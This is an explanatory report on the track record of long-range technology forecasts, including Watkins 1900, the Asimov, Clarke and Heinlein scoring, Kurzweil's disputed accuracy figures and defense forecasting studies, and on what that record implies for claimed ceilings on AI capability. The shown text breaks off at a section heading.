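# What the track record of century-scale technology forecasts implies for AI capability ceilings

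## What counts as a long-range forecast or a ceiling claim?

Technology forecasting means predicting what technologies will be able to do, when they will arrive and how people will use them. Inventors, officials and magazine writers have published such forecasts since at least the 1890s. Since the 1970s, if not earlier, a few researchers have checked each forecast in a collection against what happened, which is called retrospective evaluation. Their results bear on the claim, now often made, that artificial intelligence (AI) will advance only to a certain point.

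"What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years", an article in the Ladies' Home Journal (1900), contains both a forecast of progress and a forecast of a limit. John Elfreth Watkins, Jr. wrote it, according to The Saturday Evening Post (2011), after asking scientists and scholars what their own fields would achieve before 2001. One forecast was that Americans would telephone China as readily as they then telephoned Brooklyn from New York. Another was that air-ships would exist but would "not successfully compete with surface cars and water vessels" for passengers or freight.

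The telephone forecast came true. The air-ship forecast failed for passengers, since airlines had taken over ocean crossings from liners long before 2001, but did better for freight, most of which still moves by ship, rail and road. A reader who takes "air-ship" to mean only a dirigible would mark the whole forecast correct, and such loose wording is one reason old forecasts are hard to score. "X will happen by year Y" and "X will not happen by year Y" are the same kind of statement, because whether X happens by year Y settles both, and giving one a probability of 80 percent means giving the other 20 percent.

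In this report, a long-range forecast is about something ten or more years ahead. This threshold comes from *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), which used it for a review of past forecasting exercises. A century-scale forecast covers something roughly fifty to a hundred years ahead, or further. A ceiling claim is a statement that a capability will never pass a stated level, or will not pass it before a stated date.

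A ceiling claim with a date can be scored when that date arrives. An undated claim that a limit will never be passed is proved false if someone passes it, and otherwise stays unresolved. Anyone who counts only the resolved undated ceiling claims will therefore find that all of them were wrong, however good the reasoning behind them. Undated promises have the opposite problem, because "machines will one day do X" can come true but can never fail. A fair count needs a checking date and has to include the ceilings that nobody has passed by then.

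Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions of no change with predictions of change and found neither kind significantly more accurate. Predictions of no change are only loosely comparable to ceiling claims, since a person can expect the status quo to continue without believing that anything prevents change.

### Possibility, arrival, use and effects

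A feasibility forecast concerns what will be technically possible, such as whether a dynamo can drive a factory's machines. An arrival forecast concerns when a technology first appears, such as when the first power station opens. A deployment forecast concerns use, cost and effects, such as how many factories convert to electric power, at what cost, and whether output per worker rises. Feasibility and deployment forecasts may also include dates.

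Electrification shows how long a technology's economic effects can lag behind its invention. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which argues that AI will spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, recounts that productivity gains did not appear until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. They came once owners had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. A forecaster in the 1880s could have predicted the technology correctly and still been wrong by decades about its effects. For AI, the essay distinguishes the invention of methods, the building of products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through society. It cites a survey finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of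 working hours.

Accuracy seems to differ along these lines too. Wise found predictions of a technology's effects significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) concluded in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that experts did best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods, the simplest of which is trend extrapolation (continuing a measured trend), did best at predicting when. A hit rate for one kind of forecast is therefore weak evidence about another kind.

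Ceiling claims can be about any of these. Watkins's informants expected air-ships to fly, and even expected some to "transport men and goods", but they put a ceiling on deployment. Most ceilings people now propose for AI are feasibility claims. Some commentators, though, slide from "will not change the economy soon" to "will not be able to", and those two statements need different evidence.

### How far ahead the scored forecasts look

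Most scored collections of forecasts look between ten and fifty years ahead. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) revisits one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 for the year 2000, a span of 33 years. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores forecasts from the 1990s about weapons of 2020. Kott later explained in War on the Rocks that they chose this span because a large defense program takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science, whereas commercial forecasters seldom look more than ten years ahead.

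Longer-range forecasts are rarer. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, reported on nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which reached 30 and often more than 50 years ahead. The forecasts Wise studied dated from 1890 to 1940 and were 36 to 86 years old when the study was published. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, knew of no data set of forecasts with horizons longer than a century, and thought "medium-term" would be a better name for the forecasts of ten years or more in Muehlhauser's review. Watkins's article is one of the few sets of forecasts whose full hundred years have passed.

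The best-designed studies of forecasting cover short horizons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the tournaments that popularized the term "superforecaster", which means a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in short-range contests. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had horizons of one to six months. An earlier Tetlock project asked experts about periods of up to 25 years, but most of those forecasts could not yet be checked when Tetlock first published results in 2005.

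### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

The hit rate is the share of checkable forecasts that came true:

H = c / n

Here n is the number of checkable forecasts and c the number that proved correct. Most retrospective evaluations report the ratio c/n, because old forecasters seldom attached probabilities to their statements. But the ratio ignores how confident the forecaster was. Muehlhauser points out that getting half right is a poor result for someone who was 90 percent sure each time and a respectable one for someone who was 50 percent sure. Easy forecasts, such as a prediction that world population will exceed five billion in ten years, also inflate the ratio.

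Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true. To measure it, sort the forecasts into groups by the probability given, and compare each group's probability with the share that came true:

C = (1/n) × Σ nₖ (pₖ − fₖ)²

In this formula, nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, pₖ is the probability given, and fₖ is the share that happened. A score of zero is perfect, and 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap between pₖ and fₖ of about ten percentage points. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, by the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), gives an early example in a table of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained only about half the time. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones to some degree, but was much too sure.

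Brier's paper is better known for a score that punishes both kinds of fault at once. For yes-or-no questions the Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

The outcome xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, zero is perfect, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. (Brier's original formula also added the squared error for the event not happening, so its scores ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) Suppose Watkins had attached probabilities to three forecasts for 2001. The numbers in the second column are invented.

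| Event | Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephoning China is as easy as telephoning Brooklyn | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A train goes from New York to San Francisco in a day and a night | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Aircraft compete successfully for passengers | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.14, so the Brier score is 0.38, worse than answering 50 percent every time. The ceiling claim, in the last row, contributes most of that total. If Watkins had held it with 55 percent confidence instead of 80, the probability in that row would have been 0.45, its squared gap about 0.30, and the Brier score about 0.27. The hit rate would still have been one in three. Three forecasts are far too few to measure calibration.

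Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but writes down p, the expected squared gap is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term does not depend on p, so the best choice is p = q. Brier warned that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would fool nobody but themselves. Calling an event impossible assigns it a probability of zero, so if the event happens, the squared gap is 1, the maximum.

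### What a ceiling claim rests on

Two people may claim the same ceiling for reasons of very different strength. Most of the reasons fall under one of these heads:

- **Proof or physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, so Tarsney assumes that no future civilization can ever reach regions beyond a certain distance.
- **Limited resources.** AI may run short of power, cooling and data centers well before it meets any fundamental limit on computation, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026).
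- **The limits of a present method.** Even an optimal silicon chip may fall far below what physics allows, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observes (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*), so a limit for silicon need not be a limit for computing.
- **Human performance taken as close to the best possible.** Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the error there is unavoidable and humans are "essentially near that limit".

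Each kind of ceiling claim can fail in a different way. A ceiling based on physical law fails only if the law is wrong or someone has misapplied it, and the second is more likely. A resource ceiling rises when supply grows or when engineers need less for the same result. The paper on recursive criticality allows for this, since better algorithms reduce the computing power a given ability requires. A limit on a method applies only until somebody changes the method. Claims about human performance depend on an estimate of how much room is left above the best people, which is hard to make when nobody has yet performed at that level. The grounds for a claim therefore also suggest its reference class, the group of past cases that supplies a rate for judging a new one. For example, the record of old claims about what a particular engine could do is little help in judging a limit set by the speed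 of light.

Ord lists further limits that do not fit neatly into these categories. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts and might still fail to predict chaotic systems. Training data may lack much of what people know but never write down. An AI that improves its successors might also stall earlier because of a defect in the system it started from.

Slow progress does not imply a ceiling. Ord distinguishes a cap on the level of ability from a cap on how fast it can rise, because ability growing at a fixed maximum rate still increases without end. A cap on the level is hard to detect from measured progress. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the ability, k its early growth rate and K the ceiling. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K). When ability is at one hundredth of the ceiling, the growth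 rate is only 1 percent below k, a difference that noisy data would hide. A smooth exponential trend is therefore poor evidence that there is no ceiling, and equally poor evidence of where one lies.

Whether a ceiling appears also depends on the measure. A system's share of correct answers cannot exceed 100 percent, but its average time between mistakes can grow without bound, and Ord notes that both measures may describe the same system. A score that flattens near 100 percent shows that the test can no longer measure improvement, though the ability may still be growing.

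### Why plans depend on the answer

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. It instead proposes a ceiling on how far AI can outperform people who work with AI's help, and much of its policy advice follows from that ceiling. If the margin stays small, the essay argues, AI becomes much easier to control, and established tools such as audits, monitoring and automatic circuit breakers will provide much of that control. It wants governments to build resilience, and argues that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

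Others plan for the case in which the margin grows. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will level off near human ability or go on to exceed what large organizations can do. They leave both possibilities open and allow that the present approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade. If progress continues, they expect a series of upheavals rather than a single one. Ord discusses remedies for the more extreme case in which AI speeds up its own development, including limits on how much capability may rise per month and compulsory pauses at set levels. Someone who is sure that AI capability is about to level off would see little reason for such measures.

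Even if AI ability had a firm ceiling, a government would still need a deployment forecast, because falling costs would bring AI to a vast number of new users. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

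Planners also need a probability rather than a yes or no. A government that is 95 percent confident that AI will stop near human level and one that is 60 percent confident would both answer "yes" if asked whether it will. But by its own estimate, the second is eight times as likely to be wrong, so it has that much more reason to insure against it.

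## How often have long-range technology forecasts been right?

Published hit rates for long-range technology forecasts run from 3 percent to 86 percent. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has long predicted that machines will overtake human intelligence, got 86 percent right by his own count and 7 percent by a blogger's. Much of the spread comes from scoring choices, such as whether a forecast that came true six years late counts as right, though forecasters also differ in skill. Most people who scored large, mixed collections of other people's forecasts found that between a third and a half came true. One study of military technology forecasts found that three quarters came true, under a more generous scoring rule.

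### Three science fiction writers

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) assessed the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made outside their fiction and concluded, "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either." Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the time, had asked a small firm, Arb Research, to do the scoring. He wanted to test people who had thought a lot about future technology but were not famous for being right about it, and he chose these three because he vaguely remembered that they were called the "Big Three" of science fiction.

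Arb spent about eight weeks on the work. It gathered 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them by pattern-matching and by eye. Contractors helped to mark each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, with near misses counted as ambiguous. Arb dropped predictions unrelated to technology and sorted the rest by whether they concerned technology alone, technology and the economy, or technology and culture. Karnofsky published the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. His hit rates cover predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead and leave out the ambiguous ones. The fourth column below includes the ambiguous technology predictions and counts them as wrong.

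| Writer | All predictions | Technology alone | Technology alone, ambiguous counted as wrong | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (11 of 23) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 43% (85 of 196) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 35% (14 of 40) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov's 73 percent comes from only 15 predictions, because the scorers could not reach a verdict on eight others. Counting those eight as wrong lowers his rate to 48 percent, close to Clarke's rate. Clarke made 167 of the 216 technology predictions that got a verdict. Across all three writers, 110 of the 216 came true, or 51 percent, so a skeptic who denied them all would have been right 49 percent of the time.

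In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs, and that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1950 that unmanned orbiting craft with television equipment would almost certainly make the first surveys of the planets, which they did. In 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

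Some of the correct predictions were about limits on progress. Asimov predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Heinlein predicted that there would be no time travel and that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, although he wrote elsewhere that medicine would conquer it. Karnofsky found many of Clarke's correct predictions unimpressive because they amounted to predicting that progress would not be too exciting. Karnofsky's totals combine predictions of limits with predictions of progress, so they don't give a separate success rate for predictions of limits.

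Arb rated difficulty from 1 to 5 by guessing how far a prediction departed from what people believed when the writer made it:

1. People already generally knew it.
2. Experts agreed on it.
3. It was speculative but followed the trend.
4. It went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed.
5. It was prescient, with no trend to go on.

The last column of the table covers ratings of 4 and 5. The raters knew how the forecasts had turned out, which is a problem because a forecast that came true tends to look more obvious afterwards than it did at the time. Clarke's 1964 forecast that satellites would let friends contact each other anywhere on Earth dropped from the difficult group to a 3 while Karnofsky was writing, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change. In the strictest group, which holds difficult technology predictions with a definite date, Asimov got five of six right. If one of those five were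 marked wrong, his score would fall from 83 percent to 67.

Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb usually assumed that these looked as far ahead as the same writer's dated predictions did on average. If those averaged 40 years, an undated prediction from 1960 would be due in 2000. This allows undated predictions to be judged wrong, but the deadline is Arb's, and Clarke, for example, may have been thinking of 2100.

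Some of the marks are hard to defend. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik eight years later. The scorers marked him wrong, apparently because they took him to mean mass space travel. They marked him right for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net, which is not how air traffic control works. Arb offered readers five dollars for every cell of its spreadsheet that it changed because of their objections.

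*Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (Spicer, early 2025) tested how closely language models would agree with Arb's scoring of a single newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article on different runs, while its successor o1 found between 12 and 17. In a run that Spicer considered typical, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. It missed two predictions about fertility, one about a space station and one about returning to the moon in force.

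The model and Arb agreed fully on half of Arb's 14 predictions. This somewhat overstates the method's reliability, because Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's mostly harsher scores closer to Arb's. Stronger models would probably be more consistent, but their scores would still depend on how they interpreted Asimov.

### Kurzweil's four scores

In 2022, the blogger who gave Kurzweil 7 percent worked through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Michio Kaku, a physicist and broadcaster, got 3 percent, and Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends, got 10 percent. The blogger didn't score others on the list, including *Future Shock* author Alvin Toffler, because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future. The blogger also scored some people remembered as good forecasters, which is a biased way to choose them. One was the economist Bryan Caplan,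 who got 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions. The blogger attributed the success of the better forecasters in this second group mainly to deep knowledge of their subjects.

These scores are so far below Arb's that the two exercises almost certainly measured different things. Kurzweil's record helps show why, because several people have scored it.

Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent, based on 147 predictions he had made since the 1990s. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who promotes Kurzweil's ideas, repeated the figure and cited a list of the predictions on Wikipedia. A blogger checked that list and put the accuracy at 7 percent.

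Karnofsky summarizes two other scorings, both of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Assessors checked the predictions about 2009 in 2013 and gave about as many "true or weakly true" verdicts as "false or weakly false" ones. For the predictions about 2019, checked in 2020, false or weakly false verdicts outnumbered the others by almost three to one, and 52 percent of the predictions were judged false outright. Roughly half of Kurzweil's predictions were therefore right at ten years, and roughly a quarter at twenty.

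Credit for near misses explains little of the gap between 86 and 7 percent. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, Kurzweil's own figure falls only to 78 percent. The rest of the gap must come from which predictions each side counted and how each side interpreted them, and interpretation probably matters a great deal. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. The actual gain around then was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Since he overstated the gain when making the forecast, he may well have been generous when grading it too.

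A plausible cause of the drop between the 2009 and the 2019 predictions is that Kurzweil projects exponential growth. If a forecaster expects a capability to double every year and it actually doubles every eighteen months, the forecast is too high by a factor of about 10 after ten years and about 100 after twenty. A generous scorer might forgive the tenfold error but would be unlikely to forgive the hundredfold one. Kurzweil also moved his deadline for unlimited life expectancy, and by 2016 he was predicting that it would arrive by 2029.

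### Larger collections

A single forecaster's score depends heavily on temperament, and Kurzweil's temperament is unusual. Larger collections average over many forecasters. Fye and colleagues drew on 300 technology forecasts gathered for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as right if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

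According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38 or 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14 percent of those looking eleven years or more ahead did. Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone from Carie Mullins, one of Fye's coauthors. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, covered 16 documents that Open Philanthropy had picked because it considered them rigorous. They were published between 1964 and 2000 and included the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts, judged 761 specific enough to check,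 and managed to check 435. Under the same 30 percent rule, 152 of the 435 (35 percent) succeeded. The success rate was slightly higher for technology forecasts, at 37 percent (47 of 128), and lowest for economic forecasts, at 18 percent.

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the horizon grows, but Mullins did not. Her success rates were 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at eleven to twenty, and 36 percent beyond twenty. The two samples differ in subject and sources, and Fye and colleagues removed forecasts reaching more than twenty years ahead as outliers. Her rule for counting a forecast as a success also becomes more lenient with distance. A ten-year forecast may miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so a flat success rate is compatible with errors that grow steadily in years.

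Mullins also compared the forecasts with guesses. She estimated that dates picked at random would succeed 21 percent of the time, and concluded that all seven forecasting methods beat guessing. But her statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better. Forecasts that drew on expert opinion succeeded 17 percent of the time in this comparison, and nearly all of them came from one 1964 RAND report. The other large groups scored well above 21 percent, and forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49 percent of the time. The 21 percent estimate depends on the range of dates allowed for the guesses, and Muehlhauser did not find the study's model of guessing convincing.

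Both studies found that events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. This does not show that technology forecasters avoid excessive optimism overall, as people sometimes assume, because an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 236 had come true at some date and 187 had not. Many of the 187 concerned economic or population figures rather than inventions, so they do not all count as excessive optimism. Still, a machine that was forecast for 1985 and has not yet been built is left out of the comparison of early and late events.

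The highest figure, an average score of 0.76, comes from Kott and Perconti, who were chief scientist and director of the US Army's research laboratory. They took descriptions of the weapons of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, an Army study and a novel. They removed vague statements, which left 81, and ten senior Army scientists judged the ones in their own fields. A forecast counted as entirely true if by 2020 any technologically advanced country had such a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Judges could also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true".

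That average mixes full and partial credit, so it is not quite a hit rate. Of the 81 statements, 59 (73 percent) scored above 0.5, and 81 percent scored at least 0.5. Kott and Perconti also report that 89 percent of the forecasts pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still active. This is a weak test, since a field can stay active for decades because nobody has solved its problem.

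Karnofsky also mentions two studies that he had read only in abstract, with accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent. The 76 percent figure comes from Kott and Perconti. The 37 percent figure matches Mullins's rate for technology, but Karnofsky describes it as an overall rate. It may instead come from Fye and colleagues, whose results would also average about 37 percent if most of their forecasts were short-term.

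| Study | Sample | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30 percent of the horizon, before or after the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of 10 years or more, 128 of them about technology | The same | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 average credit |

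Kott and Perconti's rule is easier to satisfy. For example, a weapon that appeared fifteen years earlier than forecast still counts as a success, and so does a tested prototype that no army ever bought. They deliberately counted prototypes because whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and war as much as on engineering, so they scored forecasts of feasibility rather than deployment. Mullins's data give a rough idea of how much the timing rule alone matters. The success rate in her statistical sample would rise from 36 percent to 56 percent if every event that eventually happened counted as a success.

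Subject matter also accounts for some of the difference. Statements about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87 in Kott and Perconti's study, while statements about guns, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues likewise found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a larger gap in their evidence, which is that they did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee. A list of predicted technologies can show how often they arrived, but it reveals little about how often people wrongly ruled something out. Their list contains at least two ceiling claims, both from the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who expected neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns to be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. The list also contains forecasts of an airborne laser that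 could destroy aircraft and an electromagnetic gun on a gunship, so at least one forecast in each pair had to be wrong.

A much smaller study that Kott and Perconti cite had a better balance of positive and negative predictions. In 1981, its forecasters predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 percent) had proved right. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

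### Why a hit rate alone teaches so little

Muehlhauser looked to past forecasting exercises to learn how far a grantmaker can trust long-range forecasts. He concluded in 2019 that it was difficult to learn much of value from them, including the study he had commissioned from Mullins.

Vague wording is one reason it is hard to judge whether long-range forecasts came true. A 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without specifying whether doing well only on intelligence tests or beating people at chess would count. If chess was enough, IBM's Deep Blue made the forecast true in 1997, but under a broader reading it was false. Another forecast from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. What people now call the internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or millions.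 The 1964 RAND report also predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, a description that already fit the bazooka, which American soldiers had carried since 1942.

Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to judge. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was wrong by its date. But the level passed 380 around 2005, and the 30 percent rule allows a forecast made 28 years ahead to miss by eight years, so under that rule it would count as a success. Sometimes the data needed to judge a forecast are missing. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, Mullins's researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

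Few forecasters gave probabilities, and scorers often had to discard the doubts that forecasters expressed in words. Kott and Perconti turned statements like "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available by 2020" into "X will be available by 2020". They also had to ignore O'Hanlon's lengthy discussion of his uncertainties.

Muehlhauser's complaint about baselines is more serious for interpreting a figure like 44 percent. Easy forecasts inflate a hit rate, so judging skill requires knowing how a simple method, such as polling educated people at the time or extending a straight line through past data, would have done on the same questions. Hardly any old exercise has such a comparison. Tetlock's early studies of political experts avoided the problem by offering fixed answers. If a country's borders can stay the same, expand or contract, a random answer is right one time in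 three. Asimov's predictions about phones came with no list of alternatives, so no such chance rate can be calculated for them.

Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. In many long-range exercises, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody had made a definite plan to check the forecasts, and forecasters rarely competed to answer the same questions. One of Kott and Perconti's five sources was a thriller, whose author presumably cared more about the plot than about correctly predicting the state of armored vehicles in 2020. Nobody assigned forecasting methods at random, so even a clear difference in accuracy between two methods might have come from the kinds of questions each was used to answer.

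Muehlhauser knew of no large and varied collection of long-range forecasts without any of these faults. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) have since analyzed probabilities that forecasters gave in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years, but the forecasts were about geopolitics, not technology.

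### Is being right half the time good enough?

Karnofsky accepts most of this but still thinks the record is informative. He sees people repeatedly getting 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, often while stating them with far too much confidence. He considers the overconfidence a separate fault and partly a matter of custom, since few writers in the 1960s attached probabilities to their predictions. He cites Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who got about 45 percent of their forecasts for 2000 right, though Open Philanthropy leaned toward thinking they had expected to get 90 to 95 percent right.

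A forecaster who says 90 percent every time and is right 45 percent of the time gets a Brier score of 0.45, which is much worse than answering 50 percent to everything. If the forecaster had said 45 percent each time, the score would have been about 0.25. A reader who knows the track record can make that correction without the forecaster's help.

Correcting the confidence does not make the forecasts useful, though. A forecaster who answered 50 percent to every question would also score 0.25. Karnofsky's argument requires that the predictions were not obvious. Suppose well-informed people in 1964 would have given a prediction a 10 percent chance, and predictions of that kind from Asimov came true 45 percent of the time. Hearing it from Asimov should then have multiplied their odds by about seven. If they would already have said 45 percent, hearing it from Asimov should have changed nothing.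 The argument therefore depends on the difficulty ratings, which Arb guessed after the fact. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and invites readers to look through the predictions and judge for themselves.

Karnofsky also argues that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the three writers' predictions, which mostly came without probabilities, evidence or much reasoning. AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, and Open Philanthropy's staff have spent thousands of hours on reports about the question. Karnofsky had a stake in this conclusion because he had already argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He adds that his argument would hold even if the AI forecasts were only as good as Asimov's.

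Kurzweil's record fits poorly with the seemingly reasonable expectation that effort improves forecasts. He wrote several books of argument and plotted decades of data, but about three quarters of his predictions for 2019 were still judged false or weakly false.

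## What did forecasts of a century ago get right?

A few well-known texts look about a century ahead and are old enough to check: Watkins's article of 1900, J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), the To-day and To-morrow books that followed it, and Lord Birkenhead's *The World in 2030 A.D.* (1930). Nobody seems to have scored any of them in full under a stated rule, as Arb did for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The verdicts below come from comparing the original wording with what happened, and another reader would mark some differently.

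### The writers and their methods

Open Culture's *Futurist from 1901 Describes the World of 2001* (2020) describes Watkins as a civil engineer, and Gizmodo's *The Next Hundred Years* describes him as a writer of detective and mystery novels. He called the specialists he had consulted "the most learned and conservative minds in America", but he never named them, as Mental Floss's *Fact Check* points out, so nobody can tell which forecasts came from real specialists.

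Haldane, who taught biochemistry at Cambridge, gave *Daedalus* as a talk in 1923. In it he asked where recent laboratory results would lead. He presented his biology forecasts as an essay that a "rather stupid" undergraduate would read to a supervisor 150 years later, which let him give exact years without quite vouching for them.

His talk inspired To-day and To-morrow, a series of more than a hundred short books, most of them from the 1920s. Max Saunders, an English professor who wrote a book about the series, describes it in *Futurology* (Saunders, 2019). The series had no common method because the scientists, critics and campaigners who wrote for it each relied on their own judgment about their subject.

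Birkenhead was a lawyer and former Lord Chancellor. He relied on what he called the best scientific opinion and assumed that applied science would keep advancing at about the pace of his day. He also borrowed heavily from Haldane. Synthetic food, babies grown in glass vessels and a new industrial region in the Himalayan foothills appear in both books, so their agreement on these points is little extra evidence. Birkenhead's forecasts run to 2030, so most are formally unresolved, though several have no realistic chance of coming true.

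### Communication and power

Forecasts about communication did best. Watkins wrote that newspapers would print photographs of a battle in China an hour after it happened, that cameras wired to distant screens would show Americans events in Europe, and that automatic exchanges would replace telephone operators. All three came true before 2001. Each extended existing technology, and Watkins noted that people were already telegraphing photographs over short distances.

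Archibald Low predicted in his 1924 volume of the series that within a few years people would chat to friends from the street on a "pocket wireless set". He was right about the device, but the first hand-held mobile phones went on sale about sixty years later. Birkenhead expected color television in three dimensions, good enough for an Englishman to follow a cricket match in Australia from home. Color and live coverage came, but few viewers wanted the three-dimensional sets that went on sale around 2010. He also expected telephone exchanges to count the whole country's votes within twenty minutes of the last speech in a debate, so that the electorate could decide each vital issue. Engineers could have built such a system decades ago, but no country governs itself that way.

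Watkins predicted that nobody would heat or cook with coal by 2001, because electricity from water would be much cheaper. American homes did give up coal, but power stations burned it to make about half of the country's electricity in 2000, and water supplied only about 7 percent.

Haldane predicted that in four hundred years England would have rows of metal windmills feeding high-voltage cables. On windy days, surplus power would split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and in calm weather, stations would recombine the gases to generate electricity. Britain already gets roughly 30 percent of its electricity from wind, three centuries early. Large hydrogen stores of this kind hardly exist, but the forecast was for the 2320s.

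He also thought that in fifty years light would cost about a fiftieth as much, and that there would be "no more night in our cities". By his own figure, 95 percent of a lamp's radiation was invisible, so even a perfect lamp would need a twentieth of the power, and the price of electricity would also have to fall by 60 percent to reach his target. Most homes in 1973 still used tungsten bulbs that wasted over nine tenths of their energy, so the household price of light almost certainly missed that target, though cities did become much brighter at night.

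Birkenhead was certain that physicists would release the energy of the atom before 2030 and make power limitless and cheap. He put the energy in a pound of water at ten million horsepower-hours, which is close to what its hydrogen would release by fusing into helium. No power station runs on fusion. Fission power stations have operated since the 1950s, but their electricity is neither limitless nor especially cheap. He also expected coal to be a fuel of the past by 2030. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, but the world burned more coal that year than ever before.

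### Food, health and birth

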